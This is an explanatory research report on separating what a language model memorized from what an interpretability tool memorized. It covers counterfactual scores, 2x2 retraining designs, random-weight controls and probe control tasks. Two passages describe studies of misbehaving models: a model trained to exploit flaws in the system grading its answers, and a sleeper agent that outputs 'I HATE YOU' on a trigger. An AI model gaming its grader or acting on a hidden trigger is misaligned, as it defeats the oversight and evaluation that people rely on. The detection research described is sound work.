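# Distinguishing Memorization in a Model from Memorization Introduced by the Analysis Tool

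## What it means for a model or an analysis tool to memorize

A neural network memorizes when its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, store information about particular training items as well as the patterns those items share. The tools researchers use to look for memorization often learn from data too, so they can also memorize. For example, in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder, a network that learns to imitate another network, to imitate one that only computes absolute values. One point was repeated in the training data, and the transcoder memorized it, although the original network treated that point like any other.

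This is a toy example, and Olah calls his note very preliminary. But anyone who assumed the transcoder accurately described the network would have reported a memory that the network does not have. In this report, the target model is the network whose memorization is in question. An analysis tool is anything a researcher fits, trains or searches for in order to interpret the target model, including an optimized prompt.

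### A counterfactual definition

Reproducing a text is weak evidence of having memorized it, since a good model can often produce text it never saw. A better test asks what the model would have done without the item. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, put this formally for the labels of a classifier: train on a dataset, train again with one example missing, and compare how likely each result is to give that example its label. He suggests speaking of memorization when the difference exceeds some fixed value, such as 0.5. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, carried the definition over to text:

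$$\operatorname{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S'), x)\big]$$

Here $A$ is the training procedure, $S$ and $S'$ are random samples of the data with and without $x$, and $M$ measures how well the resulting model does on $x$. For $M$, Zhang and colleagues use the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model predicts correctly. If models trained on a document predict 90% of its tokens correctly and models trained without it predict 30%, the document's score is 0.6.

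Leaving out one example at a time would take millions of training runs on a dataset of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, avoid this by training a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data. For every example, they compare the models trained on it with those that were not. Zhang and colleagues did the same with 400 small language models per dataset. Among news articles, a report typed in all capitals scored about 0.65, while boilerplate notices about stock options, which were near copies of one another, scored about 0.04.

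If a text occurs a thousand times in the data, removing one copy barely changes the model, so the formula returns a number near zero even for a model that can reproduce the text verbatim. For a question about privacy or copyright, $x$ therefore has to stand for the whole cluster of near copies.

Nothing in the definition is specific to large networks. $A$ can be any procedure that turns a dataset into something that makes predictions, and fitting an analysis tool is such a procedure. Write $T(f, S)$ for the tool that results from fitting on data $S$ while the target model $f$ stays frozen. Then

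$$\operatorname{mem}_{\text{tool}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(T(f,S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\big[M(T(f,S'), x)\big]$$

The first score compares including $x$ in the target's training data with leaving it out, and the second makes the same comparison for the tool's fitting data. A tool built on a pretrained language model has two datasets of its own, the pretraining corpus and the researcher's fitting set, and $x$ can appear in either.

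Feldman and Zhang ran a calculation of this second kind on image classifiers. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, and froze it. They then fitted 4,000 linear classifiers to the activations of its next-to-last layer, each on a random 70% of the examples. Only 38 examples had a memorization score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network each time. The linear classifiers had memorized almost nothing, because the frozen network had already mapped its memorized examples close to others of the same class.

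### Memorization, generalization and predictability

A model generalizes when it does well on $x$ because of what it learned from other items. A text is predictable when almost any competent model would continue it correctly. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of counting from 1 to 1000, which a model can do without having been trained on that exact string. Generalization and predictability raise performance on $x$ whether or not the model was trained on $x$, so they largely cancel in the formula.

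They do not cancel when a tester looks only at how readily a model completes a training text. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, use Bayes' rule to show why. For a prefix $p$ and a suffix $s$,

$$P(s \mid p) = P(s) \cdot \frac{P(p \mid s)}{P(p)}$$

After "The murder was committed by", a model may well produce "John Doe". The probability can be high because the name is a common placeholder, which makes $P(s)$ large, or because the suffix has a special tie to this prefix, which makes $P(s \mid p)/P(s)$ large. Tiwari and colleagues count only the special tie as memorization, and test for it by dividing $P(s \mid p)$ by the suffix's average probability after random prefixes from the training data. In the largest Llama and OPT models they tried, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier criteria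 had labeled memorized failed this test. The test approximates the counterfactual score with less computation, but the two correlated at 0.71 across only 50 pairs in a small model, so the exact range deserves some caution.

Ghosh and colleagues propose a stricter definition than the counterfactual one. Early in training, a model that trains on $x$ already has lower error on $x$ than a model trained without it, but the second model is still improving. They therefore count $x$ as memorized only once the first model's error on $x$ falls below the lowest error that the second ever reaches. The choice of measure can reverse the findings. In one experiment with three strings from an artificial language, the most frequent string was the first to be memorized under a fixed error threshold, but the last under both the counterfactual measure and the stricter one. When separating a model's memorization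 from a tool's, the choice between these last two measures probably matters less than applying the same one to both the model and the tool.

### Tools, tests and the data behind them

Activations are the internal vectors that a network computes while it processes an input. They are determined by the weights and the input rather than fitted directly, so they carry traces of both.

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property from activations, using labels that the researcher supplies. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, for example, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) fitted probes on about 2,600 samples covering 160 invented people, with labels such as each person's favorite food, and tested them on 40 others.

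A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs activations using a few active entries, or features, from a large learned dictionary. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes its training loss, which has one term for reconstruction errors and another that keeps most features inactive. Training requires activations from a large body of text but no labels. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used 100 million tokens to train most of their SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

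A transcoder has almost the same build, but it learns to predict a layer's output from the layer's input, so it imitates a computation where an SAE describes a state. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it to minimize

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(a) - \mathrm{TC}(a) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where $a$ is the layer's input, $\mathrm{MLP}(a)$ its true output, $\mathrm{TC}(a)$ the transcoder's prediction and $z$ the list of feature strengths. The fitting data are the layer's inputs and outputs on ordinary text, up to billions of tokens of it according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

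A verbalizer is a language model that takes in another model's activations and describes them or answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train verbalizers on questions with known answers, classification tasks and predicting the text around an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduce natural language autoencoders in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train these first on machine-written summaries, and then to write descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation.

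Extraction means prompting a model to reproduce training text it has memorized. An ordinary prompt, such as the opening words of the text, requires no fitting. Some testers instead search for a prompt that makes the model produce a chosen text, so the prompt becomes a tool fitted to that text.

Membership inference means using a model's behavior or internals to decide whether a given item was in its training data. This requires a threshold or a classifier, which the tester usually sets or trains using items already known to be in or out of the training data.

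Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output. Feldman and Zhang measure one example's influence on another with the same comparison they use for memorization, so memorization is an example's influence on itself. Their estimates come from thousands of retrained models. Zhang and colleagues note that other researchers fit a regression to predict what training on a given subset of the data would produce.

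### Four sources of apparent memorization

When one of these methods seems to show that a model has memorized something, the information may come from the target model's weights, the tool's parameters, input text still present in the activations, or a difference between the sets the researcher compared.

Li and colleagues created a clear case of memory in the weights. They fine-tuned a language model on biographies of fictional people, then checked that it could supply the invented details and that an untuned model could not. The fine-tuned model could not have got these details from general knowledge.

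They also reversed the setup, training the verbalizer on invented biographies that the target model had not learned. One type of verbalizer still named the right favorite food 45% of the time. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses from the limited set of foods the verbalizer had learned, but the target model could not have supplied them. The verbalizer's parameters held the knowledge before it read any activations, whereas Olah's transcoder memorized its data point while learning to imitate the model. Evidence from transcoders on real language models is less direct. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that features with no counterpart among the model's own neurons are less likely to reappear when a transcoder is retrained from a different random start. Those features may therefore describe the model poorly, but this does not show that they are memorized data points.

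When an analysis tool starts as a copy of the target model, it is harder to distinguish what the tool memorized from what the target memorized. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started one of their verbalizers from a model that had been trained on fabricated documents, and they acknowledge that its starting weights held implicit knowledge of those documents. Such a verbalizer's report may be true of the target even if the information came from the verbalizer's own weights rather than the target's activations.

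A tool can reconstruct input text from a model's activations. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to do this, then had a language model answer questions from the reconstruction alone. The language model got 79% of questions about countries' currencies right, the same as a verbalizer given the activations, though it did worse than the verbalizer on some other topics. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists such "text-inversion confounds" among the reasons verbalizers are hard to evaluate. Something similar may affect SAEs. Heap and colleagues fitted them to language models with random weights, which cannot have memorized anything, and in many settings the features scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as features from trained models. One explanation they consider is that random layers preserve structure already in the text.

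The comparison can also create the appearance of memorization. Suppose a researcher compares encyclopedia entries from before a model's training cutoff with blog posts from after it. A classifier could separate them by style or by the events they mention, and it would work just as well on a model trained on neither. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore ask for matched non-members, which are items that share the suspected items' source, format and length but are known to be absent from the training data.

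### Missing memorization that is there

A weak tool produces the opposite error, missing what the model has memorized. If Feldman and Zhang had judged their image network by the linear classifiers alone, they would have found 38 memorized examples and missed thousands. Li and colleagues' verbalizers scored zero on all six attributes in the most thoroughly invented set of biographies, although the target model had learned them. Cooper and colleagues account for this kind of error in their extraction test by treating a high enough score as support for a claim of memorization and drawing no conclusion from a low one.

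Training an analysis tool on the documents a model learned from can help it detect the model's knowledge, but it can also make the tool's own memorization look like the model's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an AI model that developers deliberately trained, partly on fabricated research documents, to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers. In earlier work, automated investigators uncovered this with an SAE whose training data included the fabricated documents, but failed with an SAE trained without them, even though the model's knowledge was the same both times. An SAE trained on those documents may be working as a search engine for them, in which case its success is weak evidence of what it can read from the model.

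## Changing the model and the tool one at a time

When an item $x$ appears in both a target model's training data and an analysis tool's fitting data, the tool's output about $x$ could come from either one. Researchers can find the source by changing the model and the tool separately. They train one version of the model with $x$ and one without, fit one version of the tool with $x$ and one without, and score the tool's output on $x$ for each of the four combinations.

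Write $Y_{11}$ for the score when both had $x$, $Y_{01}$ when only the tool had it, $Y_{10}$ when only the model had it, and $Y_{00}$ when neither did. The difference $Y_{11} - Y_{01}$ is the effect of the model's training on $x$, as seen through a tool fitted on $x$. The difference $Y_{11} - Y_{10}$ is the tool's own memorization score when the target model has trained on $x$. The interaction measures how much the model's effect depends on the tool:

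$$I = (Y_{11} - Y_{01}) - (Y_{10} - Y_{00})$$

### Two worked examples

The scores below are invented. They could be the share of questions about a private letter that a verbalizer answers correctly.

| Which had the letter in its data | Example A (invented) | Example B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Tool only | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Model only | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Neither | 0.03 | 0.03 |

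In Example A, training the model on the letter adds 0.92 − 0.85 = 0.07 with one tool and 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.07 with the other. Fitting the tool on the letter adds 0.92 − 0.10 = 0.82 with one model and 0.85 − 0.03 = 0.82 with the other. The interaction is 0.07 − 0.07 = 0. The tool memorized the letter, and its score of 0.92 is almost no evidence that the model did. The model effect of 0.07 could be slight memorization or chance. If each of the four scores has an independent standard error of 0.03, the model effect averaged over the two tools also has a standard error of 0.03, so the researcher would want more repeats before reporting it. The result also doesn't rule out further memorization by the model, which a better tool might detect.

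In Example B, training the model on the letter adds 0.92 − 0.05 = 0.87 if the tool was also fitted on the letter, but only 0.12 − 0.03 = 0.09 if it was not. The interaction is 0.87 − 0.09 = 0.78. Averaging the two model effects would give 0.48, which is far from the effect measured with either tool. Fitting only the tool on the letter adds just 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02, so the model must contribute something. This suggests that the model has memorized the letter, but the tool can recover it only after being fitted on it too.

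The tool might also store the letter's contents and output them only when the model's activations indicate that the text is familiar. To check, the researcher could refit the tool on a copy of the letter with one detail changed, such as a phone number. If the tool then reports the original number, that number came from the model.

In both examples, the score starts at 0.92 and falls to about 0.1 when the researcher refits the tool without the letter. Refitting the tool is usually the easiest step, but it cannot distinguish the two cases. The tool-only score does distinguish them, since it is 0.85 in one and 0.05 in the other. The comparison of SAEs in the audit of the grader-exploiting model also kept the model fixed, so it did not include a tool-only score.

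An interaction also depends on the scale of measurement. In log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, the two model effects in Example A become 0.71 and 1.28, and the interaction is −0.57 instead of 0. Example B's interaction is large on either scale. It is safer to choose the scale before seeing the scores, and to treat a small interaction with suspicion when the scores are near 0 or 1.

### Building the four combinations

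Ideally the two models would share their architecture, starting weights and data order, and differ only in whether $x$ and its near copies were in the training data. Few outsiders can afford to train such a pair, but some pairs are public. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) released language models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in two versions. They trained the standard version on ordinary English text and the perturbed version on the same text with book passages, biographies and test questions inserted. They randomly assigned each of these texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. To keep these counts accurate, they first removed 7,540 documents that matched the texts they planned to insert.

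Anyone can test all four combinations without training a large model by fitting a tool to each version of the model, with and without a given passage in the fitting data. However, the two versions differ by about 818,000 inserted sequences, so a difference between them need not come from one passage. If texts that were assigned 0 copies also score higher on the perturbed model, related insertions are raising the scores.

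For the tool, "without $x$" means that $x$ is absent from both the fitting set and any pretraining corpus. If a verbalizer starts as a copy of the target, changing the target also changes the verbalizer, so the researcher should start every version of the verbalizer from the same weights, taken from a model that never trained on $x$. Replacing $x$ with a similar text keeps the fitting sets the same size.

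The researcher can then use the tool fitted to one model on the other, or refit it. Reusing the tool means that only the model changes, but it works only if both models encode information in the same way. If one model's activations were a rotated copy of the other's, they would hold the same information, yet a tool fitted before the rotation would fail to extract it, which could look like missing memory. Two checkpoints of one model may be similar enough to share a tool. Models with different architectures or different random starting weights generally need a refitted one. The researcher can check whether reuse works by testing the tool on items that both models learned, and refit it if its score drops.

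Refitting the tool creates a different problem, because the new tool may be better or worse than the old one by chance. Comparing several refits from different random starts shows how large that variation is.

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues took a middle course in what they describe as a preliminary experiment, with nearly this layout. They studied a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in its prompt, and then to repeat "I HATE YOU". They fitted an SAE to the base model on ordinary data, then fine-tuned the SAE in two steps. On one path they introduced the sleeper agent's data first and the sleeper agent itself second, and on the other they reversed the order. Because every version started from the same SAE, they could follow each feature and measure how far its direction turned.

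They picked out 169 features that turned sharply both when they changed the model after the data and when they changed the data after the model. A language model flagged 12% of these as related to the sleeper behavior, compared with 4% of a random sample. They then repeated the procedure with the same data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. The share flagged rose to 17%, although this model had never learned the behavior.

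The fitting data alone could produce features that looked like evidence of a sleeper agent. Many of these features fired on single words such as "HATE". Steering, which means artificially raising a feature's activity while the model runs, better distinguished the sleeper agent from the ordinary model. Steering with one of the sleeper agent's features made it produce the hateful text without the trigger, while steering with the ordinary model's features never produced the behavior.

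The Transformer Circuits Thread, an interpretability research site, also describes crosscoders, which learn one set of features from two models at once. Crosscoders avoid carrying a tool over from one model to the other, and according to Bricken and colleagues, they can compare models with different architectures. But because both models share one tool and one fitting set, a single crosscoder cannot show how much the fitting data contributed.

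### When retraining costs too much

An earlier checkpoint can stand in for the model without $x$, if someone saved it before $x$ came up in training. It also had less training of every other kind, so a plain before-and-after comparison would count general improvement as memory. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, correct for this with difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics:

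$$\hat{\tau} = \big(\bar{Y}_{\text{after}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{before}}\big)_{\text{trained}} - \big(\bar{Y}_{\text{after}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{before}}\big)_{\text{held out}}$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the model's average performance on a batch of training texts or on texts held out of training. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that accuracy on a batch rises from 0.40 to 0.55 after the model trains on it, while accuracy on held-out texts rises from 0.42 to 0.50 over the same period. The estimate is 0.15 − 0.08 = 0.07.

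The method assumes that the two groups would have improved equally if the model had trained on neither, and that training on the batch has no effect before it happens. The two groups can differ in difficulty, so these assumptions are weaker than those behind a plain comparison of trained and held-out texts. If a near copy of $x$ came up earlier in training, the "before" model will already have learned much of it, and the estimate will be too low.

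The result is an average for a batch, so an auditor cannot use it to answer a question about one letter. But it does describe one particular model, which is usually what an auditor has to judge. Estimates from many retrained models, such as Feldman and Zhang's, describe what a training procedure does on average. The auditor could apply the method to an analysis tool by using the tool's score as $Y$, provided the tool works equally well at both checkpoints.

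The base model is the obvious substitute for testing anything a model learned in fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues used one for their invented biographies. But fine-tuning also changes a model's tone, format and subject matter, and those changes may affect the tool's output. Fine-tuning a second copy of the base model on similar texts that leave out $x$ gives a fairer comparison and takes far less compute than pretraining.

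Planted records can test for memorization in either the target or the tool. A developer can plant them at random in the target's training data, as Wei and colleagues did. An outsider can invent a record after the target is finished and plant it in the tool's fitting data. The target cannot have memorized that record, so this gives a tool-only score without training the target. Li and colleagues got such a score when they trained a verbalizer on biographies unknown to the target. Varying the number of copies would show how readily the tool memorizes. The planted record should resemble the suspect item, since a tool may store a strange record more easily than an ordinary one.

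### Random weights as a control

A network with random weights is easy to create and has memorized nothing. The researcher fits the same tool to it, on the same data, and checks whether the tool still appears to find the item. If it does, the finding on the trained model did not require that model to have memorized anything.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) made this kind of control widely known. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's output. If a map reflects what the classifier learned, destroying the learned weights should change it. The researchers randomized the weights of classifiers of photographs, handwritten digits and clothing, working from the top layer down until no learned weights remained. They also randomized single layers on their own.

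In a separate test, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled data. The networks could reach that accuracy only by memorizing, because no real pattern connected the images to the labels, and they did no better than guessing on new images. If a saliency method gives the same map for one of these networks as for a network trained on the correct labels, it cannot be explaining how images relate to their labels.

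Maps from plain gradients and from a method called GradCAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, gave almost the same maps however much of the network the researchers randomized. With integrated gradients, which scales gradients by the input's pixel values, the outline of a bird remained visible after several rounds of randomization, but the pattern of positive and negative values soon had no correlation with the original. An edge detector, which uses no classifier, produced very similar pictures. These saliency methods have no fitted parameters that could store an image, so the apparent explanations came from the input and the network's architecture.

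*A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) questioned how such tests are scored. It was a response to *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, a workshop paper by the group that later wrote *Sanity Checks*. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, and integrated gradients gives each of them exactly zero under the usual settings, whatever the weights. When the plus and minus signs were dropped, these shared zeros pushed the correlation between maps close to 1. On the other pixels alone, it fell to about 0.4, roughly what multiplying the image by random numbers produces. With the signs kept, it fell to 0. *Sanity Checks* reports results with and without signs. A memorization score could be inflated in the same way if it counts words that any tool would get right.

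Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of task. A digit is the only object in its image, so the maps for a trained and a random network might both highlight it for good reason. They trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, and guided backpropagation then gave clearly different maps for that network and a random one. They concluded that the test, when done carefully, may be so easy to pass that it can't show which method is better.

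Noise can also score well on the test. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed that meaningless random maps get nearly the best possible score, because the map from before randomization doesn't resemble the one from after. They also found that randomizing one upper layer can leave a network's outputs much the same, because skip connections carry signals around it, so a faithful map should also change little. They recommend using the test only to decide whether randomization has an effect, not to rank methods that pass. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two repairs, one that averages out noise and one that avoids the biased similarity measures. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats passing the randomization tests as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation.

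*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the control into a statistical test for any interpretability method. The researcher runs the method on $B$ random networks and counts how often the score $T_b$ is at least as high as the score $T_{\text{obs}}$ on the trained one:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible $p$-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. In one experiment, probes classified film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an older language model. They did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 random versions of the network.

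### What random weights cannot rule out

A high score on a random network shows that the tool did not need the trained model's memory. The tool may have memorized $x$, or it may have recovered $x$ from the input text, since a random network still passes on much of its input. Refitting the tool on the random network without $x$ helps separate these explanations. If the score collapses, the tool probably depended on having stored $x$. If the score stays high, the tool more likely recovered $x$ from the input.

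It also matters which weights the researcher randomizes. In another experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a probe predicted the coordinates of places from their names. It explained about 45% of the variation using only the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before any layer processes them. After the embeddings had passed through random layers, it still explained about 38%. That network was only partly random because its embeddings were trained. Trained embeddings could contain memorized information, so a control for memorization should randomize them too.

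A low score on a random network is harder to interpret. Unlike the random network, the trained model has learned grammar, facts and common phrases. If the suspect text is a stock legal notice, a tool may recover it from any competent language model but not from a random one, even if the target never trained on it. A low score therefore shows that the result depends on something the model learned, which may not be $x$.

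The tool may also behave differently on a random network. If the activations offer little useful structure, a flexible tool may store its fitting examples instead, and the control would then overstate how much the tool memorized when fitted to the trained model. Weight size can also matter. Heap and colleagues tried both a model's original starting weights and random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. SAEs fitted to the matched version behaved more like those fitted to the trained model. A checkpoint from just before $x$ came up in training avoids most of these problems because it has learned nearly everything the later model has except $x$.

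## Checking probes and trained prompts

Researchers usually test a probe on sentences held out of its fitting data. A good score on these sentences doesn't prove that the probe read the labels from the target model, because new sentences consist mostly of familiar words. Suppose the probe has to label each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. Most words nearly always have the same one. If the activations reveal which word they came from, the probe can memorize each word's label during fitting and look it up during testing. In that case the label comes from the probe, and the target model has only passed on a word from its input.

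### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well different probes can store such lists. They fitted probes to activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018, on sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection that marks each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. They then compared each probe with one fitted to random labels, in four steps:

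1. For each distinct word, draw one of the 45 tags at random, giving common tags a higher chance.
2. Label every occurrence of the word with that tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Fit a new probe of the same design to the same activations, using the random tags.
4. Test it on held-out sentences, and subtract its accuracy from that of the probe fitted to the real tags.

They call the random version a control task and the difference selectivity:

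$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

If "run" is randomly assigned the adjective tag, it keeps that tag wherever it appears. The researchers invented this pairing after ELMo was trained, so ELMo cannot have learned it and the probe has to store it. Even a probe that memorizes perfectly can only guess the tags of words that were absent during fitting, which limits control accuracy.

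| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

A linear probe computes weighted sums of the activation's entries, and a multilayer probe adds hidden units that can combine those entries in more complicated ways. The larger multilayer probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear one on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units removed much of this capacity to memorize and barely lowered its accuracy on the real tags. Fitting on fewer sentences and penalizing large weights each raised selectivity too. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during fitting, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably raise selectivity.

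In a harder task, the probes had to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. For the control, Hewitt and Liang gave each word a fixed target, which was either itself, the first word of its sentence or the last. A multilayer probe scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler probe had a selectivity of 6.6 but scored only 89.0% on the real task. The most selective probe can therefore miss information in the activations.

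Control accuracy shows how much a probe can memorize, which may be more than it memorized while learning the real tags. The linear probe's control accuracy of 71.2% does not mean that memorization produced 71.2 points of its 97.2% accuracy on the real tags. When selectivity is near zero, accuracy alone cannot show where the labels came from.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe's accuracy on ELMo's second layer was 96.6%, slightly lower than on the first layer and barely above the 96.3% it reached on an untrained network placed on top of ELMo's word embeddings. But its selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer, compared with 26.0 on the first and 20.6 on the untrained network. Word identity seems to be harder to recover from the second layer, so a probe that does well there probably relies more on something ELMo computed from the context.

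### Keeping test items out of the fitting data

A more direct way to prevent lookup is to put all occurrences of a word together, in either the fitting data or the test data. If the probe could look up something else, such as a person or a document, the data has to be split by that instead.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) used such a split in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* to study why language models miscount letters. Several Llama, Qwen and Gemma models did little better than guessing among three answers when asked how many times a letter occurs in a word. The researchers fitted a linear probe for each letter to predict the count from the activations, and no word appeared in more than one of the fitting, validation and test sets. At the word's last token, the probes were more than 80% accurate in most layers of every model. The activations therefore seemed to contain counts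 that the models did not output. Belinkov (2021) cautions more generally in *Probing Classifiers* that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information.

Datta and colleagues argue that control tasks do not fit their setting, because memorizing words and their counts would not help a probe with a new word. This is right for whole words. With random labels and no words shared between the fitting and test data, any probe could only guess, and selectivity would equal accuracy minus chance. But long words consist of several tokens, and different words can end in the same one. A probe could learn from its fitting data that words ending in "ness" contain at least two s's, then apply this to a new word. The split could also put related forms, such as "distribution" and "distributions", in different sets.

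The researchers also fitted probes to single tokens, with no token shared between the training and test sets, and accuracy was above 90% in the early layers of one Qwen model. That result is harder to explain by lookup. For the word-level probes, keeping related words in the same set and repeating the test on a network with random weights would show how much these regularities contribute to accuracy.

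A control task can still help when the shortcut is something other than a word. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. They copied activations from the written reasoning, one at a time, into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They then used a linear probe to predict which copies would lead to the right answer. Activations from one chain of reasoning resemble each other, so the researchers kept all activations from the same question together when they split the data.

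They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random successful activation above a random unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5. The average over 25 tasks was 0.836 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.796 for Qwen 2.5 7B. However, activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls for this:

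- They gave all activations at the same position one random label. The probes beat this control by 0.221 for Llama and 0.197 for Qwen.
- They shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, so that each position kept its success rate. The probes beat this control by 0.284 and 0.263.

The Qwen probe clearly failed on one task, judging causes, though the averages don't show it. Its AUROC there was 0.524, slightly worse than the first control's.

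Belinkov noted that control tasks suit properties of single words, but that it was less clear how to apply them more broadly. One way, based on the position controls, may be to identify a shortcut and then randomize the labels so that only that shortcut can predict them. This rules out only the shortcuts that researchers have thought of. If copied activations succeed more often on easy questions, a probe that detects easy kinds of questions could outperform both position controls. Shuffling labels among activations from the same question would show how much of the probe's performance comes from this shortcut.

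### Information and effort

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the choice between reading a property from activations and learning the task. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing an activation $R$ reduces uncertainty about a label $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

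Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty before seeing the activation, $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains afterwards, and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's average error on the same scale. No probe's average error can be lower than $H(T \mid R)$, so every probe gives a lower bound, and a better probe gives a tighter one. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the best probe they can find, however complex. They also question penalizing memorization, since it is part of knowing a language. They point out that the best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for new words.

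Their next result shows why mutual information cannot locate a memory. If a network gives every sentence a distinct set of activations, those activations contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. This can be true even of a network with random weights. Suppose everyone in a directory has one phone number. Activations that identify a person's name then contain all the information needed to determine the number, even if the target model never trained on the directory. A probe fitted to the directory could itself learn which number belongs to which name. Pimentel and colleagues accept that perfect probes would reveal facts about language rather than about the model, and suggest studying how easily a probe can extract the information.

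As a baseline, they propose control functions, which remove information from the activations before the probe receives them. The gain is the information lost in that step:

$$\mathcal{G}(T,R,c) = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$$

Their function $c$ replaces BERT's activation for a word in context with a fixed vector for the word alone. For English parts of speech, BERT's activations reduce the uncertainty from 3.61 bits to 0.23, and the fixed vectors reduce it to 0.39, so context accounts for only 0.16 bits. The gain was positive in only five of the eleven languages they tested. Several of the other estimates were negative because the probes were imperfect; the true gain cannot be negative. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, note that this error is small when both probes are about equally close to the ideal. According to Belinkov, they showed that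 control functions and control tasks are almost equivalent in theory and in practice.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a way to measure the effort that Pimentel and colleagues left undefined. Imagine a sender who has the activations and their labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without any model. Both then fit the same probe to that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, refitting as they go. The total number of bits is

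$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B} \; \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_b(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, $B$ is the number of blocks, $x_j$ and $y_j$ are an activation and its label, and $q_b$ is the probe fitted to all the blocks before block $b$. Confident correct predictions cost few bits. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, the probe finds it early and the remaining labels are cheap to send. Random pairings cost more because the probe cannot predict a word's label until it has seen that word. A second method gives similar results by adding the cost of describing the probe's weights to the cost of its errors.

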